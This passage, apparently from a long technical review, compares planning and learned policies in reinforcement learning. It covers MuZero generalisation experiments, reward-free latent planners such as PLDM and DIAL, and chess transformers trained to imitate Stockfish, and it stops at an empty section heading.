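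Tasks also differed in which use of search they needed during training. Sokoban agents scored 0 when they used search only to gather data, and Acrobot agents scored 0 when they used it only to set targets. The Acrobot failure seems to have come from a poor model, since these agents began to earn rewards when Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to reproduce its observations.

They then limited how deep the search could go during training. Trees only two steps deep were enough for reasonable play, even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper search improved performance in Sokoban, Go, Acrobot and Ms. Pacman, but worsened it in Minipacman. Using the scoring rule beyond the first move mattered only in Go. In the other tasks, the search could use the rule to compare first moves and then follow the policy.

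Training on such short searches can teach long plans because each round builds on the last. If the value function already summarises ten steps, a two-step search produces targets that account for twelve, and the next round starts from there, much as in value iteration. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that another possible explanation is that popular benchmarks, perhaps including Sokoban, may not require sophisticated reasoning, in which case the finding would reflect the tasks more than planning itself.

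All of these agents were tested on the same kinds of situation they were trained on. Their scores therefore measure how much search contributes to performance on familiar tasks, but not whether it helps on unfamiliar ones.

### When the search goes beyond what training covered

Hamrick and colleagues tested the trained parts beyond their training conditions, first by giving finished agents more search than they had trained with. With 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 percentage points lower than ordinary MuZero's, which they tentatively attribute to compounding error. Replacing the learned model with the game's own simulator improved the median by only about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, but the simulator had an unfair advantage there because it leaked information that the agent could not see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

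MuZero failed most strikingly when its search was replaced with breadth-first search, which examines every action at one depth before going deeper. This version ignored the policy's priors and chose the move with the highest estimated value. Performance collapsed after any amount of this search, even with the perfect simulator. In Sokoban, which has five actions, five simulations are enough to try every first move once. An agent that then chose the move with the highest estimated value did substantially worse than the policy did without searching.

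The value function was at fault. It had trained on states that MuZero's own play reached, so its estimates were probably less accurate after moves that MuZero seldom made. A search that tries every move and picks the one with the highest estimate will often pick one that is overestimated. Suppose one of five moves is good, and each of the other four has an independent 20% chance of looking better than it. The search then picks the wrong move 59% of the time (1 − 0.8⁴). The prior normally prevents this by keeping the search close to the moves MuZero usually makes.

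The next experiment bears most directly on generalisation. Separate Minipacman agents trained on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then played in new ones. Some of the new mazes came from the program that generated the training mazes. For the out-of-distribution test, the agents played in a hand-made maze modelled on the one in Ms. Pacman.

With the learned model, search improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they dropped sharply. Search with the simulator gave better results and helped most when agents had trained on few mazes, so an accurate model can make up for some unfamiliarity. But the value function and policy still did not fit the new maze, so scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the test mazes, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

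Hamrick and colleagues see a dilemma in this. In a hard task, search needs a good value function or policy to guide it. If these don't generalise to a new situation, the search will fail there even with an accurate model. If they do, the agent could act on them directly, and it is unclear what the model adds. The researchers suggest that designing policy networks that capture something about how the world works may matter as much, or more.

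The dilemma seriously weakens the argument that planners generalise because the rules of a world stay the same, but it doesn't refute it, because a value function can generalise in part. Suppose a value function is accurate in a new maze only within five squares of the exit. A reactive policy that relied on it would have no useful estimates 12 squares away, while a ten-step search with an accurate model would reach squares where the estimates are good. The left-or-right example is another intermediate case, in which the policy is wrong but the values are right, so search corrects the policy. How often real tasks resemble these cases is an empirical question. Minipacman did so only to a limited extent, as the low ceiling on the scores indicates.

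### MuZero against a matched agent without planning

Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021), in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, found a more favourable result. Jessica Hamrick and Théophane Weber worked on both this paper and the earlier experiments. The paper compares MuZero Reanalyse with a Q-learning agent that shares its code, network design and method of replaying old experience. The Q-learning agent learns the value of each action from the rewards that follow. It normally takes the action with the highest value but occasionally moves at random to explore.

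Both agents trained on Procgen, a set of 16 video games whose levels are generated by a program. They trained for 30 million frames on 500 levels of each game at the hard setting, then played levels they had never seen. Scores are scaled so that 0 is the benchmark's minimum for a game and 1 is its maximum. On the new levels, MuZero averaged 0.50 and the Q-learning agent 0.36. MuZero also slightly outscored the best previous method, which was designed for this kind of generalisation and reached 0.485 after 200 million frames.

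However, a planner differs from a Q-learner both in having a model and in using it to plan. Anand and colleagues therefore built a third agent that learned to predict five steps ahead, as MuZero does, but never planned with those predictions. They also trained versions of MuZero and this agent that had to reconstruct the screen from the latent state.

| Agent | Score on new levels | Score with screen reconstruction |
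|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Q-learning with a model but no planning | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Q-learning | 0.36 | Not reported |

Learning a model without planning closed 0.09 of the 0.14 gap, about two-thirds, and planning closed the remaining 0.05. Learning to predict the future apparently gave the network better internal summaries of the game, which helped it on new levels even though it never simulated anything when choosing a move. With reconstruction, the agent that did not plan scored 0.54, more than MuZero scored without reconstruction. These scores are medians of three to five training runs, so small differences may not be reliable.

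Scores varied widely between games. In Miner, MuZero scored 0.59 on new levels, compared with 0.15 for the agent that had a model but didn't plan. In Chaser, MuZero scored only 0.24, while the other agent scored 0.68. MuZero did worse than even plain Q-learning on a few games, which Anand and colleagues attribute to poor models that lead to bad plans. A different kind of extra training, which taught the model to identify which later frame could follow the present one, raised MuZero's score in Chaser from 0.24 to 0.89.

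No agent did well in the Procgen game Maze, though mazes might seem well suited to planning. MuZero scored 0.58 on the levels it had trained on and −0.25 on new ones, while plain Q-learning scored −0.41 on new ones.

The number of training levels mattered more than any of these differences in design. MuZero's average on its training levels hardly changed, but its average on new levels rose steeply:

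| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The figures for 10 and 100 levels each come from a single run, but the trend is large. A planner trained on ten levels generalised far worse than a Q-learning agent trained on 500. This fits the Shanghai team's claim that varied data matter more than architecture.

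### New tasks for a robot arm

Procgen tests procedural generalisation. To test task generalisation, Anand and colleagues used Meta-World, a collection of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. They trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks and tested them on different ones, first without further training and then after 10 million frames of practice.

| Training tasks | Agent | Success on training tasks | New tasks, no practice | New tasks, after practice |
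|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| 10 | Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| 45 | MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| 45 | Q-learning | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |

MuZero did better on new tasks without practice, but it still failed at roughly three-quarters or more of them. After training on 45 tasks and practising the new ones, it no longer had an advantage in final success. The comparison didn't include an agent that has a model but doesn't plan, so it doesn't establish whether planning produced the early lead. Reconstructing the screen didn't help consistently here, although it did in Procgen.

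Anand and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the weak transfer. The training data came from play aimed at the old tasks, so the model may have been inaccurate in the situations a new task led to. The model may also have represented what the old rewards depended on at the expense of everything else, which is a risk with value-equivalent models. The agent also had to discover the new reward, because it cannot tell from even a perfect model of how the arm moves whether the task is to push an object or pick it up. In the relocated-reward example, by contrast, the planner switched at once because its model already included the change.

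### Why the two studies differ in emphasis

Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning alone is not enough for strong generalisation, while Anand and colleagues conclude that planning improves it. These conclusions are largely compatible, because the two papers define planning differently and compare different agents. In the maze experiment, Hamrick and colleagues varied how much trained agents searched in a new maze, which isolates the effect of planning at decision time. Anand and colleagues compared whole agents, and their definition of planning includes any use of the model to choose moves, generate training data or set training targets. Their gain of 0.05 could therefore come entirely from the effect of search on training.

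Seen this way, both sets of results suggest that planning helps more during training than when the agent acts. A policy trained by search may cope better with new levels because it learned from better targets, and it could keep that advantage after the search is switched off. The agents in one paper also trained on no more than 100 mazes, while those in the other trained on 500 levels of each game. Since search depends on a value function that generalises, and varied training helps to produce one, planners should look better in the more varied setting.

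### How accurate the model is for unfamiliar behaviour

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how accurately MuZero's learned model predicts returns. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. From many starting states, they listed every possible sequence of actions up to a fixed length (eight for the pole, four for the other tasks) and compared the model's predicted return for each sequence with the true return.

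The less likely an agent was to choose a sequence of actions, the worse its model predicted the outcome. Even for the agent's usual behaviour, errors grew with the length of the prediction. Models saved early in training also made inaccurate predictions about the behaviour that the same agents adopted later, clearly in the pole and spacecraft tasks and less clearly in Breakout. This limits what planning can discover, because searching deeper in a model won't reveal a better way of acting if the model doesn't predict that it will lead to better results.

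To test the learned model on its own, He and colleagues gave every action the same prior and replaced the learned value function with random rollouts inside the model. This search worked to some extent in the pole task, though much less well than the same search with the true rules, and it failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout. When they restored the learned priors, planning improved on the policy alone in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but never in Breakout.

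The prior thus saves time and also steers the search towards actions whose outcomes the model predicts well. In the left-or-right example, a prior of 0.05 would have kept a good move out of the search for 54 simulations. If the model had been badly wrong about that move, the same low prior would have protected the agent from a mistake. This protection becomes a drawback in a new situation where the right behaviour is something the agent seldom did in training. The model is then at its least reliable, and the prior also discourages the search from trying that behaviour.

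He and colleagues suspect that the model helps mainly by giving MuZero a richer internal representation of values and policies, and that planning with it adds comparatively little. Their experiments cannot settle this, but results from the Procgen agent that had a model and never planned also suggest it. He and colleagues tested only models trained in MuZero's original way, on two fairly small tasks and one Atari game. Procgen scores were higher with extra training signals, which suggests that better models are possible.

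An inaccurate model can still be useful in familiar games. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) examined MuZero's latent states in 9-by-9 Go, the five-in-a-row game Gomoku and three Atari games. The states became gradually less accurate as the model predicted further ahead, but MuZero still played effectively because its planning corrected for the errors.

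## Planning against learned policies in unseen mazes and on new tasks

MuZero's search relies on a policy and a value function learned from earlier play, and Hamrick and colleagues found that these did not generalize to a new maze. A planner with a picture of its goal needs neither, because it can judge an imagined future by how close it comes to the picture. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such a planner in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* and compared it with five methods that learn a policy. All six learned from recordings of an agent moving about, with no rewards and no chance to practise. LeCun co-wrote the paper and the planner follows his JEPA design, so this is a test of his argument by people who favour it.

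### A planner without a value function

Sobal and colleagues call their planner PLDM, for "planning with a latent dynamics model". It has an encoder h and a predictor f, which work like MuZero's encoder and dynamics function, except that f doesn't predict rewards, only the next latent state. In training, h encodes the first image of a recording, and f then predicts the latent state after each recorded action in turn. Training reduces the squared distance between each predicted latent state and the encoding of the image recorded at that step.

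An encoder could satisfy this objective perfectly by giving every image the same latent state, but planning would then be impossible. PLDM's training therefore includes terms that keep the latent features varying from image to image and reduce duplication among them. Removing the variation term cut success in a simple navigation task from 98.0% to 13.4%, and removing the duplication term cut it to 29.2%.

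To act, PLDM encodes the current image as ẑ₀ and the goal image s_g as h(s_g). It then scores a candidate sequence of H actions by adding up how far each predicted state is from the goal:

cost = ‖h(s_g) − ẑ₁‖ + ‖h(s_g) − ẑ₂‖ + … + ‖h(s_g) − ẑ_H‖, where ẑₜ₊₁ = f(ẑₜ, aₜ)

Minimising the sum favours plans that reach the goal early. Suppose the latent state were just the agent's position in a corridor, with the goal three squares to the right. Three steps right would give a sum of 2 + 1 + 0 = 3, while waiting twice and then taking one step right would give 3 + 3 + 2 = 8.

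Walls make this cost less reliable. Suppose the goal is two squares away behind a wall, and the way round takes six steps, at distances of 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 from the goal. If the planner looks six steps ahead, the distances add up to 13 for the detour and 12 for standing still, so it stands still. If it looks seven steps ahead, the total for standing still rises to 14, while the detour's stays at 13, so it takes the detour. A good value function would favour the detour even with a shorter lookahead. PLDM doesn't have one, so it has to look far enough ahead for the detour to have the lower total. Latent distances need not match distances on the floor, but the same problem can arise.

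PLDM's actions are continuous movements, so it cannot try them all. Instead, it uses a sampling method, model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which makes 500 randomly altered copies of the current plan and computes the cost of each with the model. The new plan is an average of the copies, weighted in proportion to e^(−cost/λ). A smaller λ gives the lowest-cost copies more influence. With λ = 1 and three copies that cost 10, 11 and 14, the weights are 72%, 27% and 1%. If those copies start by moving 2 units right, 1 unit right and 1 unit left, the new plan starts by moving 1.7 units right.

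The agent makes the first move of the plan, takes in the new image and plans again. Replanning at every step, PLDM took 16.0 seconds to complete a 200-step episode, compared with 3.6 seconds for one of the learned policies. When PLDM replanned only every fourth step, it took 4.8 seconds and kept 95% of its success rate. Replanning every 32nd step was faster than the policy, at 2.2 seconds, but kept only 62% of the success rate.

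### Two rooms and a door

The researchers created 23 datasets of varying size and quality, using two kinds of navigation task. In the simpler task, the agent is a dot in an image of two rooms joined by a door. It starts in one room and has 200 steps to reach a random point in the other.

Four of the learned policies are *goal-conditioned*, meaning they take both the current state and the goal as input. GCBC imitates the recorded actions. GCIQL learns how useful each action is for reaching a goal, and CRL learns which goals are reachable from which states. HIQL has one policy that picks subgoals and another that reaches them. The fifth method, HILP, learns a map of distances and a policy for moving across it.

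Each method trained on three million steps. About 35% of the recordings in the good dataset passed through the door, while every recording in the other dataset stayed inside one room.

| Method | Success with good data | Success with no recording through the door |
|---|---|---|
| HILP | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | 86.0% | 8.4% |
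| PLDM | 79.6% | 34.4% |

PLDM's score with good data is uncertain. It scored 79.6% in the main comparison, the lowest of the six, but Sobal and colleagues also report 97.4% and 98.0% on good data in the same task, which would put it second to HILP. With any of these scores, planning had no advantage over the best policy when good data were plentiful.

When the training data had no recordings of movement through the door, PLDM did better than the goal-conditioned policies, but its lead over HIQL could be due to chance, because the figures are averages of three training runs and HIQL's results varied by about 14 percentage points. HILP's lead over all the other methods is far too large to be chance.

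HILP learns latent states whose distances match the number of steps between situations. Two points on either side of a wall may be close together in the image, but if walking from one to the other through a door takes 40 steps, training pushes their latent states towards being 40 units apart. HILP then trains a policy that can move in any requested direction through this latent space. To reach a goal, the policy heads towards the goal's latent state. If the distances are right, this also takes it along the route through the door.

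A goal-conditioned policy is mostly trained on a state and a goal from the same recording. If no recording passes through the door, the policy is never trained to reach a goal in the other room. HILP's policy only needs to learn to move in different directions, which it can do inside one room. Sobal and colleagues suggest that this explains HILP's success, but they do not test it. With no recording connecting the rooms, HILP must also have extrapolated its distances from one to the other, perhaps because positions on the two sides of the doorway look much alike. PLDM had to extrapolate too, because its model had no examples of passing through the door.

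The two methods performed more similarly when the recordings were merely short or aimless. The longest trip in the two rooms takes about 90 steps, so an agent trained on 16-step recordings has to combine what it learned from several of them, which researchers call *stitching*. HILP and PLDM could do this, while the goal-conditioned policies failed. HILP and PLDM also did best when trained on recordings of random movement, in which the agent mostly jittered around its starting point. PLDM needed the least data, and succeeded almost half the time after training on only a few thousand steps.

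The NeurIPS abstract of *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* describes the planner's stitching as comparable to that of leading model-free methods. That is fair for short recordings, but not for the door test, where HILP succeeded almost three times as often as the planner.

Sobal and colleagues repeated the stitching test with a simulated four-legged body in a U-shaped maze. The body's state has 29 numbers and each action has eight, so its movements are much harder to model than those of a dot. PLDM and HILP reached every goal, even after training on short recordings, which caused the other methods to fail. Each method had only ten trials.

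They also trained two planners to reconstruct the image, one of them adapted from DreamerV3, a system that learns in imagined situations. These succeeded 26.2% and 24.0% of the time in the two rooms, against 97.4% for PLDM. The result supports LeCun's preference for predicting latent states, but reconstruction raised MuZero's scores in Procgen. The results differ possibly because the agent here is a small dot, so a network can reconstruct most of the image correctly while losing track of the dot.

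### Mazes that training did not cover

The second task tests procedural generalisation. Each maze is a 4-by-4 grid of walls and open squares, and the agent has momentum, so its actions change its velocity instead of moving it directly. The methods trained on 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts and then had to reach goals in new ones. The training data always totalled one million steps of random movement, so agents with more layouts had fewer steps in each.

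When trained and tested on the same maze, every method succeeded at least 97% of the time. PLDM generalised best to new mazes. With five training layouts, it succeeded on new mazes about 99% of the time, while the learned policies failed.

Sobal and colleagues also compared each new maze with the most similar training maze and counted the squares that differed. As this number grew, every method except PLDM got worse.

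HILP failed here despite its perfect scores in the two rooms. The researchers plotted its latent distances to find out why. In a training maze, the distance from a chosen point increased smoothly with the number of steps to that point. In a new maze, the distances were noisy and no longer meaningful, which left HILP's policy without reliable distances to follow.

The mazes are small, and the rules for generating them allow fewer than 40,000 layouts. The tests were also small, with 40 trials for each number of training layouts and 25 for each degree of difference. Part of PLDM's advantage may come from its network's design. For the mazes, Sobal and colleagues gave it a convolutional predictor. Once such a network has learned what happens when the agent hits a wall in one place, it can predict the same thing elsewhere.

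### A new task without new training

In PLDM, only the cost function specifies the task, so changing it changes the task without retraining either network.

To demonstrate this, the researchers returned to the two rooms and added a chaser that always took the shortest path to the agent. They gave PLDM the chaser's position as its "goal" and reversed the sign of the cost, so the planner searched for actions that would take the agent as far as possible from the chaser in latent space. They adapted HILP similarly, by reversing the direction given to its policy. Both methods used networks trained on the good data, with no further training.

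PLDM evaded the chaser more often than HILP and was farther from it at the end of the episode. The comparison excluded the goal-conditioned policies because they can only be given a state to reach, not one to avoid.

This is an easy kind of task generalisation, because the new task uses the same notion of distance as the old one and the experimenters tell the agent exactly what has changed. In that respect the chase test resembles the relocated reward in the two-move example more than MuZero's tests in Meta-World. HILP's result also shows that a learned policy can accept a new objective if its designers give it a suitable input.

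### Why PLDM generalised where MuZero's search did not

Anand and colleagues found that MuZero did very badly on new Procgen levels after training on ten, yet PLDM needed only five training mazes. Several differences between the systems could explain this, but these explanations are interpretations, since Sobal and colleagues did not run MuZero or vary the differences one at a time.

The planners differ most obviously in how they evaluate imagined futures, which may explain their different results. MuZero depends on its trained value function and policy, while PLDM compares its predictions directly with the goal. HILP fits this explanation, because its learned distances, which serve much the same purpose as a value function, failed in new mazes. PLDM's encoder also had to transfer to new mazes, but it did not have to learn the number of steps between any two points in them.

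The training data may matter just as much. He et al. found that MuZero's model was accurate mainly for actions MuZero was already likely to take. PLDM's maze recordings came from random movement, which is poor for a policy to imitate but lets a model learn the results of many kinds of action, so the recordings suited the planner better than its rivals. The two-room results fit this explanation, since the goal-conditioned policies were competitive with good data but fell behind with poor data.

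The tasks were also simpler than Minipacman, which has ghosts, or Procgen, which includes many kinds of game. The agent could see the whole maze, nothing else moved, and the same action in the same state always had the same result. Plans in a 4-by-4 maze don't need to be very long, which limits both compounding errors and the trouble that walls cause for a distance-based cost. Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only navigation, not robot manipulation or tasks in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

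### Latent planners and distant goals in 2026

Later planners apply the same idea to a wider range of simulated tasks. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) explains that DINO-WM (2024) takes its latent states from DINOv2, a pretrained image model whose weights stay fixed. LeWorldModel (LeWM, 2026) learns its encoder and predictor together, as PLDM does.

These planners commonly search with the cross-entropy method (CEM). It draws random action sequences from a bell curve, keeps those that end closest to the goal in latent space, and fits a new bell curve to them. After several rounds, most of the samples lie near a good plan. In the version *DWM* (2026) describes, the agent then carries out the first action and plans again.

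This approach is weaker when goals are further away. *Dynamics-Informed Action Learning for Goal-Conditioned Latent Planning* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several planners on four tasks: moving between two rooms, pushing an object into place, reaching with an arm and moving a cube. The paper's planner, DIAL, is based on LeWM. The table shows average success for goals 25 and 50 steps away.

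| Planner | 25 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| PLDM | 79.5% | 52.5% |
| DINO-WM | 84.8% | 43.5% |
| LeWM | 85.8% | 63.0% |
| DIAL | 96.0% | 78.0% |

The two columns are not strictly comparable. Jiang and colleagues took most of the 25-step scores from earlier papers, which used different amounts of search, but ran the 50-step tests under one set of conditions. Every plan covered 25 steps, so a planner could simulate reaching the nearer goals, but for the farther ones it had to use latent distance to estimate whether it was making progress. A wall that hides a detour poses the same difficulty.

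*Beyond a single latent space* (2026) gives two reasons why distant goals are hard. Errors compound, and distances between points in a high-dimensional space tend to become similar. A state 30 steps from the goal may then look hardly closer than one 60 steps away, which gives the search little guidance.

Jiang and colleagues tried to improve the search's starting point. CEM normally begins with a bell curve centred on zero, whatever the goal. DIAL adds a network that takes the current and goal latent states and outputs an estimate of an action that leads from the first towards the second. The world model predicts the result of that action, the added network estimates the next one, and so on. CEM then runs as usual, but with its first bell curve centred on the resulting sequence.

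This first proposal raised success by 3.5 percentage points for goals 25 steps away and by 16.0 points for goals 50 steps away when the full search tried 9,000 imagined sequences per plan. With only 300 sequences, the gains were 13.5 and 27.0 points. To check whether the goal mattered, the researchers gave the extra network a goal from a different episode. Proposals for the right goal did better than proposals for the wrong one by 21.5 points on average, so the benefit came from information about the goal and not just from starting the search somewhere other than zero.

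The average combines very different results across tasks. In another test with goals 50 steps away, where each search also started from the previous plan, the goal-based proposal raised success in the two-room task from 42% to 92%. It raised success by four percentage points in the cube task and lowered it by four in each of the other two, but each of these changes amounts to only two episodes out of 50. In all four tasks, the extra network's guesses were less accurate than always guessing the average action, so they were useful only as hints for the search to correct.

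The proposal plays a similar role to the prior in MuZero's search, so a planner that began without a learned policy gains something like one when goals are far away. That could bring back the problem Hamrick and colleagues identified, because a learned guide may not suit a new situation. DIAL's tests don't show whether this happens, since the models trained on recordings from the same four tasks.

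An alternative is to split the route into stages. *Beyond a single latent space* trains one model for detailed movements and another for longer stretches. The model for longer stretches produces subgoals, and the detailed model finds movements that reach them, as in LeCun's example of the trip to Paris. A planner called HWM also works this way, according to *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*.

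*LeWAM* (2026) trains world modelling and action modelling together. On a simulated puzzle, it succeeded 80.7% of the time, compared with 44.0% for a policy that imitated recorded actions. With goals 100 steps away, its success rate averaged 46.2% over four tasks, compared with 10.9% for LeWM, another planner.

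## Chess networks that play without search

Chess has long been a standard example of a game that demands planning. In *AI planning in the imagination*, Martin and Sandholm (2023) listed it with Go, Sokoban, Pacman and the number puzzle 2048 as games in which every leading system planned while it played and no reactive approach had matched the planners. The following year, a Google DeepMind team tested how close a reactive network could come to the planners in chess. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to reproduce the judgements of Stockfish, a leading chess program that searches, and then let it play without searching. This is amortised planning on a much larger scale than the Sokoban policy of Groshev and colleagues.

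### Copying a search engine's judgements

Ruoss and colleagues took their training positions from 10 million games on Lichess, a free chess site. Removing duplicates left about 530 million positions. They gave Stockfish 50 milliseconds to assess each legal move in each position, which produced 15.3 billion assessments. A single machine would have needed about 24 years to do this.

Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The researchers converted this into an estimated chance of winning:

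win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

An advantage of one pawn becomes 59%, and an advantage of three pawns becomes 75%. Any forced checkmate counts as 100%, however many moves it takes.

The network is a transformer, the design behind large language models, and the biggest version has 270 million weights in 16 layers. It takes a position and one candidate move as input, and outputs a probability for each of 128 bands of winning chances. A separate program lists the legal moves, the network evaluates each one, and the system plays the move with the highest average winning chances. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so the system runs the network about 30 times per turn.

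The network never computes the position that a move leads to, so it does not plan in the sense of simulating futures. Ruoss and colleagues also trained two alternatives. One predicts Stockfish's top move in a single pass. The other rates positions instead of moves, so it uses the rules of chess to generate the position after each legal move, which makes it a one-move planner. They compared small versions of all three, trained on equal numbers of examples. The one-move planner and the original move-rating network were about equally strong, so one step of exact look-ahead brought no clear benefit. The move-predicting network was about 250 rating points weaker, perhaps because the best move alone carries less information than a numerical assessment.

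### Playing strength in 2024

On the Elo scale used for chess ratings, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, and one rated 400 points above should score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. Ruoss and colleagues entered their network in a tournament against AlphaZero, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. They also tested each system on 10,000 puzzles, counting a puzzle as solved only if the system found the whole sequence of moves.

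| System | Search during play | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 270-million-weight network | None | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero's policy network | None | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero's value network | One move ahead | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela's policy network | None | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela's value network | One move ahead | 2418 | 95.9% |
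| Leela | 400 simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, as used for training | 50 ms per legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |

The network finished 412 Elo points behind the version of Stockfish used to train it, which means an expected score of about 9%. The best evidence for the value of search comes from comparing a system with its own policy network playing without search. Search added 693 points to AlphaZero's policy network and 566 to Leela's.

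Puzzle scores understate the gap between the network and AlphaZero with search. The network solved almost as many puzzles, but its rating was 171 points lower. A puzzle tests one position known to have a winning line, while a game requires dozens of sound decisions, and one mistake can lose it. Strong human players who reviewed the network's games against other programs traced most of its losses to a single tactical blunder in each game.

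The network is best known for its rating of 2895 against human players in fast "blitz" games on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Its Lichess rating against other programs was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: people often resign lost positions while programs play on, programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and ratings from the two groups may not be comparable. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski, 2026) avoids the word "grandmaster" for such networks. Online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in long games.

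The network also had some help from Stockfish's search in its games on Lichess. The network has no memory of earlier moves and gives the same top score to a checkmate in three moves as to one in five, so it can keep switching between winning plans without completing any. To prevent this, the system played Stockfish's choice if the network's five best moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed.

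Amortised planning saved time, but how much depended on the engine used for comparison. The network took an average of 57 milliseconds per move, while the Stockfish procedure that generated its training data took about 1,500. Leela took only 116 milliseconds with 400 simulations and was far stronger than the network.

### General evaluation or stored answers?

The network may have learned to evaluate chess positions in general, or it may be interpolating among millions of stored answers, but it is not just looking up positions from its training data. About 15% of the ordinary test positions, mostly openings, also appeared in training, but only 1.33% of the puzzle positions did. Even if the network solved every repeated puzzle from memory, it would still have solved 95.3% of the others.

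Interpolation is harder to rule out, because a new position may closely resemble many old ones. A good test is to make a small change that alters the right move. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), which describes networks built for Leela, includes a position where the network pushes a pawn to trap an enemy rook. If the researchers remove a single white pawn, the trap fails and the network no longer tries it. The network is therefore sensitive to at least some details that matter only because of what happens later, though this is a single hand-picked example.

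The training experiments suggest that variety and depth both matter. Ruoss and colleagues trained a small network on positions as often as they occur in real games, so many openings were repeated. It solved 49.9% of the puzzles, compared with 83.3% when every distinct position was equally likely to appear. They also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of weights the same. The success rate was 40.5% with four layers and 81.3% with 16, but no higher with 32. This would make sense if the network used its layers to calculate in steps, but the experiment doesn't show what it calculates. Miłosz and colleagues cite separate evidence of look-ahead inside one of Leela's networks.

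Chess960, a stricter test of general evaluation, shuffles the starting order of the pieces on each side's back row but keeps their usual moves and the aim of checkmate. A nine-million-weight version of the network had a Lichess rating of 2054 against programs in ordinary chess but only 1539 in Chess960. Lichess rates the variants separately, so the 515-point difference is a rough measure, but Ruoss and colleagues concluded that the change in starting positions was too large for their models to handle.

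### Positions that training left out

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, examined such failures more closely. They trained a network with 270 million weights on the same collection of positions, using the single-pass design that outputs a move directly. Before training, they removed every position with a combination of pieces possible only after a pawn has reached the far side and become another piece, such as three white queens or two white bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions made up less than 0.5% of the data.

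The system did not restrict the network to legal moves, so the researchers could count its illegal ones. They also checked how often its move matched the top move of a newer version of Stockfish.

| Positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with excluded sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
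| Test positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards crowded with white knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network's ability to follow the rules transferred well to the puzzles with excluded sets of pieces, where it made only four illegal moves in 1,000. Each of these moves fit the piece's usual pattern, but the piece was pinned, meaning that moving it would expose the king to capture. The network dealt correctly with nearly all of the 342 positions that contained a pin.

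Its ability to choose good moves transferred less well, although match rates are hard to compare between puzzles and starting positions. A puzzle usually has only one good move, which makes agreement with Stockfish more likely, while a starting position has several. The network's choice was among Stockfish's top ten in 88.8% of the Chess960 starting positions, but Mészáros and colleagues note that only about 12 opening moves are realistic candidates. If Stockfish's top ten all come from those 12, picking one of the 12 at random would succeed 83% of the time. On the crowded boards, the network usually followed the rules for how pieces move but seldom found a good move, with only 13.8% of its choices in Stockfish's top ten.

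Full games against weakened versions of Stockfish showed the same contrast. The network played 100 games against each of five versions, set to skill levels 0 to 4 out of 20.

| Game | Network's score | Place among six players |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 61% | 3rd |
| Chess960 | 36% | 5th |
| Horde | 15% | 6th |

In the Chess960 games, full-strength Stockfish made the first ten moves for each side, so a lack of memorised openings can't fully explain the network's lower score. The network was also worse at judging the later positions, while its opponents could search from any position. This is the clearest sign in these chess experiments that search works better than a copied policy when the situation changes.

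In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. The comparison is less even here because the opponent was a special version of Stockfish with the variant's rules programmed in, while the network was given no indication that the goal had changed. Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde. The network still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, where its tendency to capture pieces happened to serve the new goal, and 31 of 250 as White.

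The network's similar Lichess ratings in very fast ordinary chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571) are weak evidence that it coped with the shuffled start, because it played only 100 games of each kind and faced very different opponents. Its opponents were human in 14% of the ordinary games and 57% of the Chess960 games, and their average rating was 1572 in the former and 2041 in the latter. The network lost 35% of the ordinary games and 63% of the Chess960 games. Mészáros and colleagues conclude that it plays the two almost equally well against the site's users, and suggest that people also rely on familiar patterns, so the shuffled start handicaps both sides.

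This network was also much weaker than the best one from 2024. It learned to predict only the best move, from a sixteenth as many examples. A stronger network might adapt better, but the small network that Ruoss and colleagues tested had the same difficulty with Chess960. Together, the results suggest that training a network to imitate search gives it an evaluation that works across ordinary chess and somewhat beyond it, but becomes less reliable as positions become more unusual.

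### Training beyond imitation

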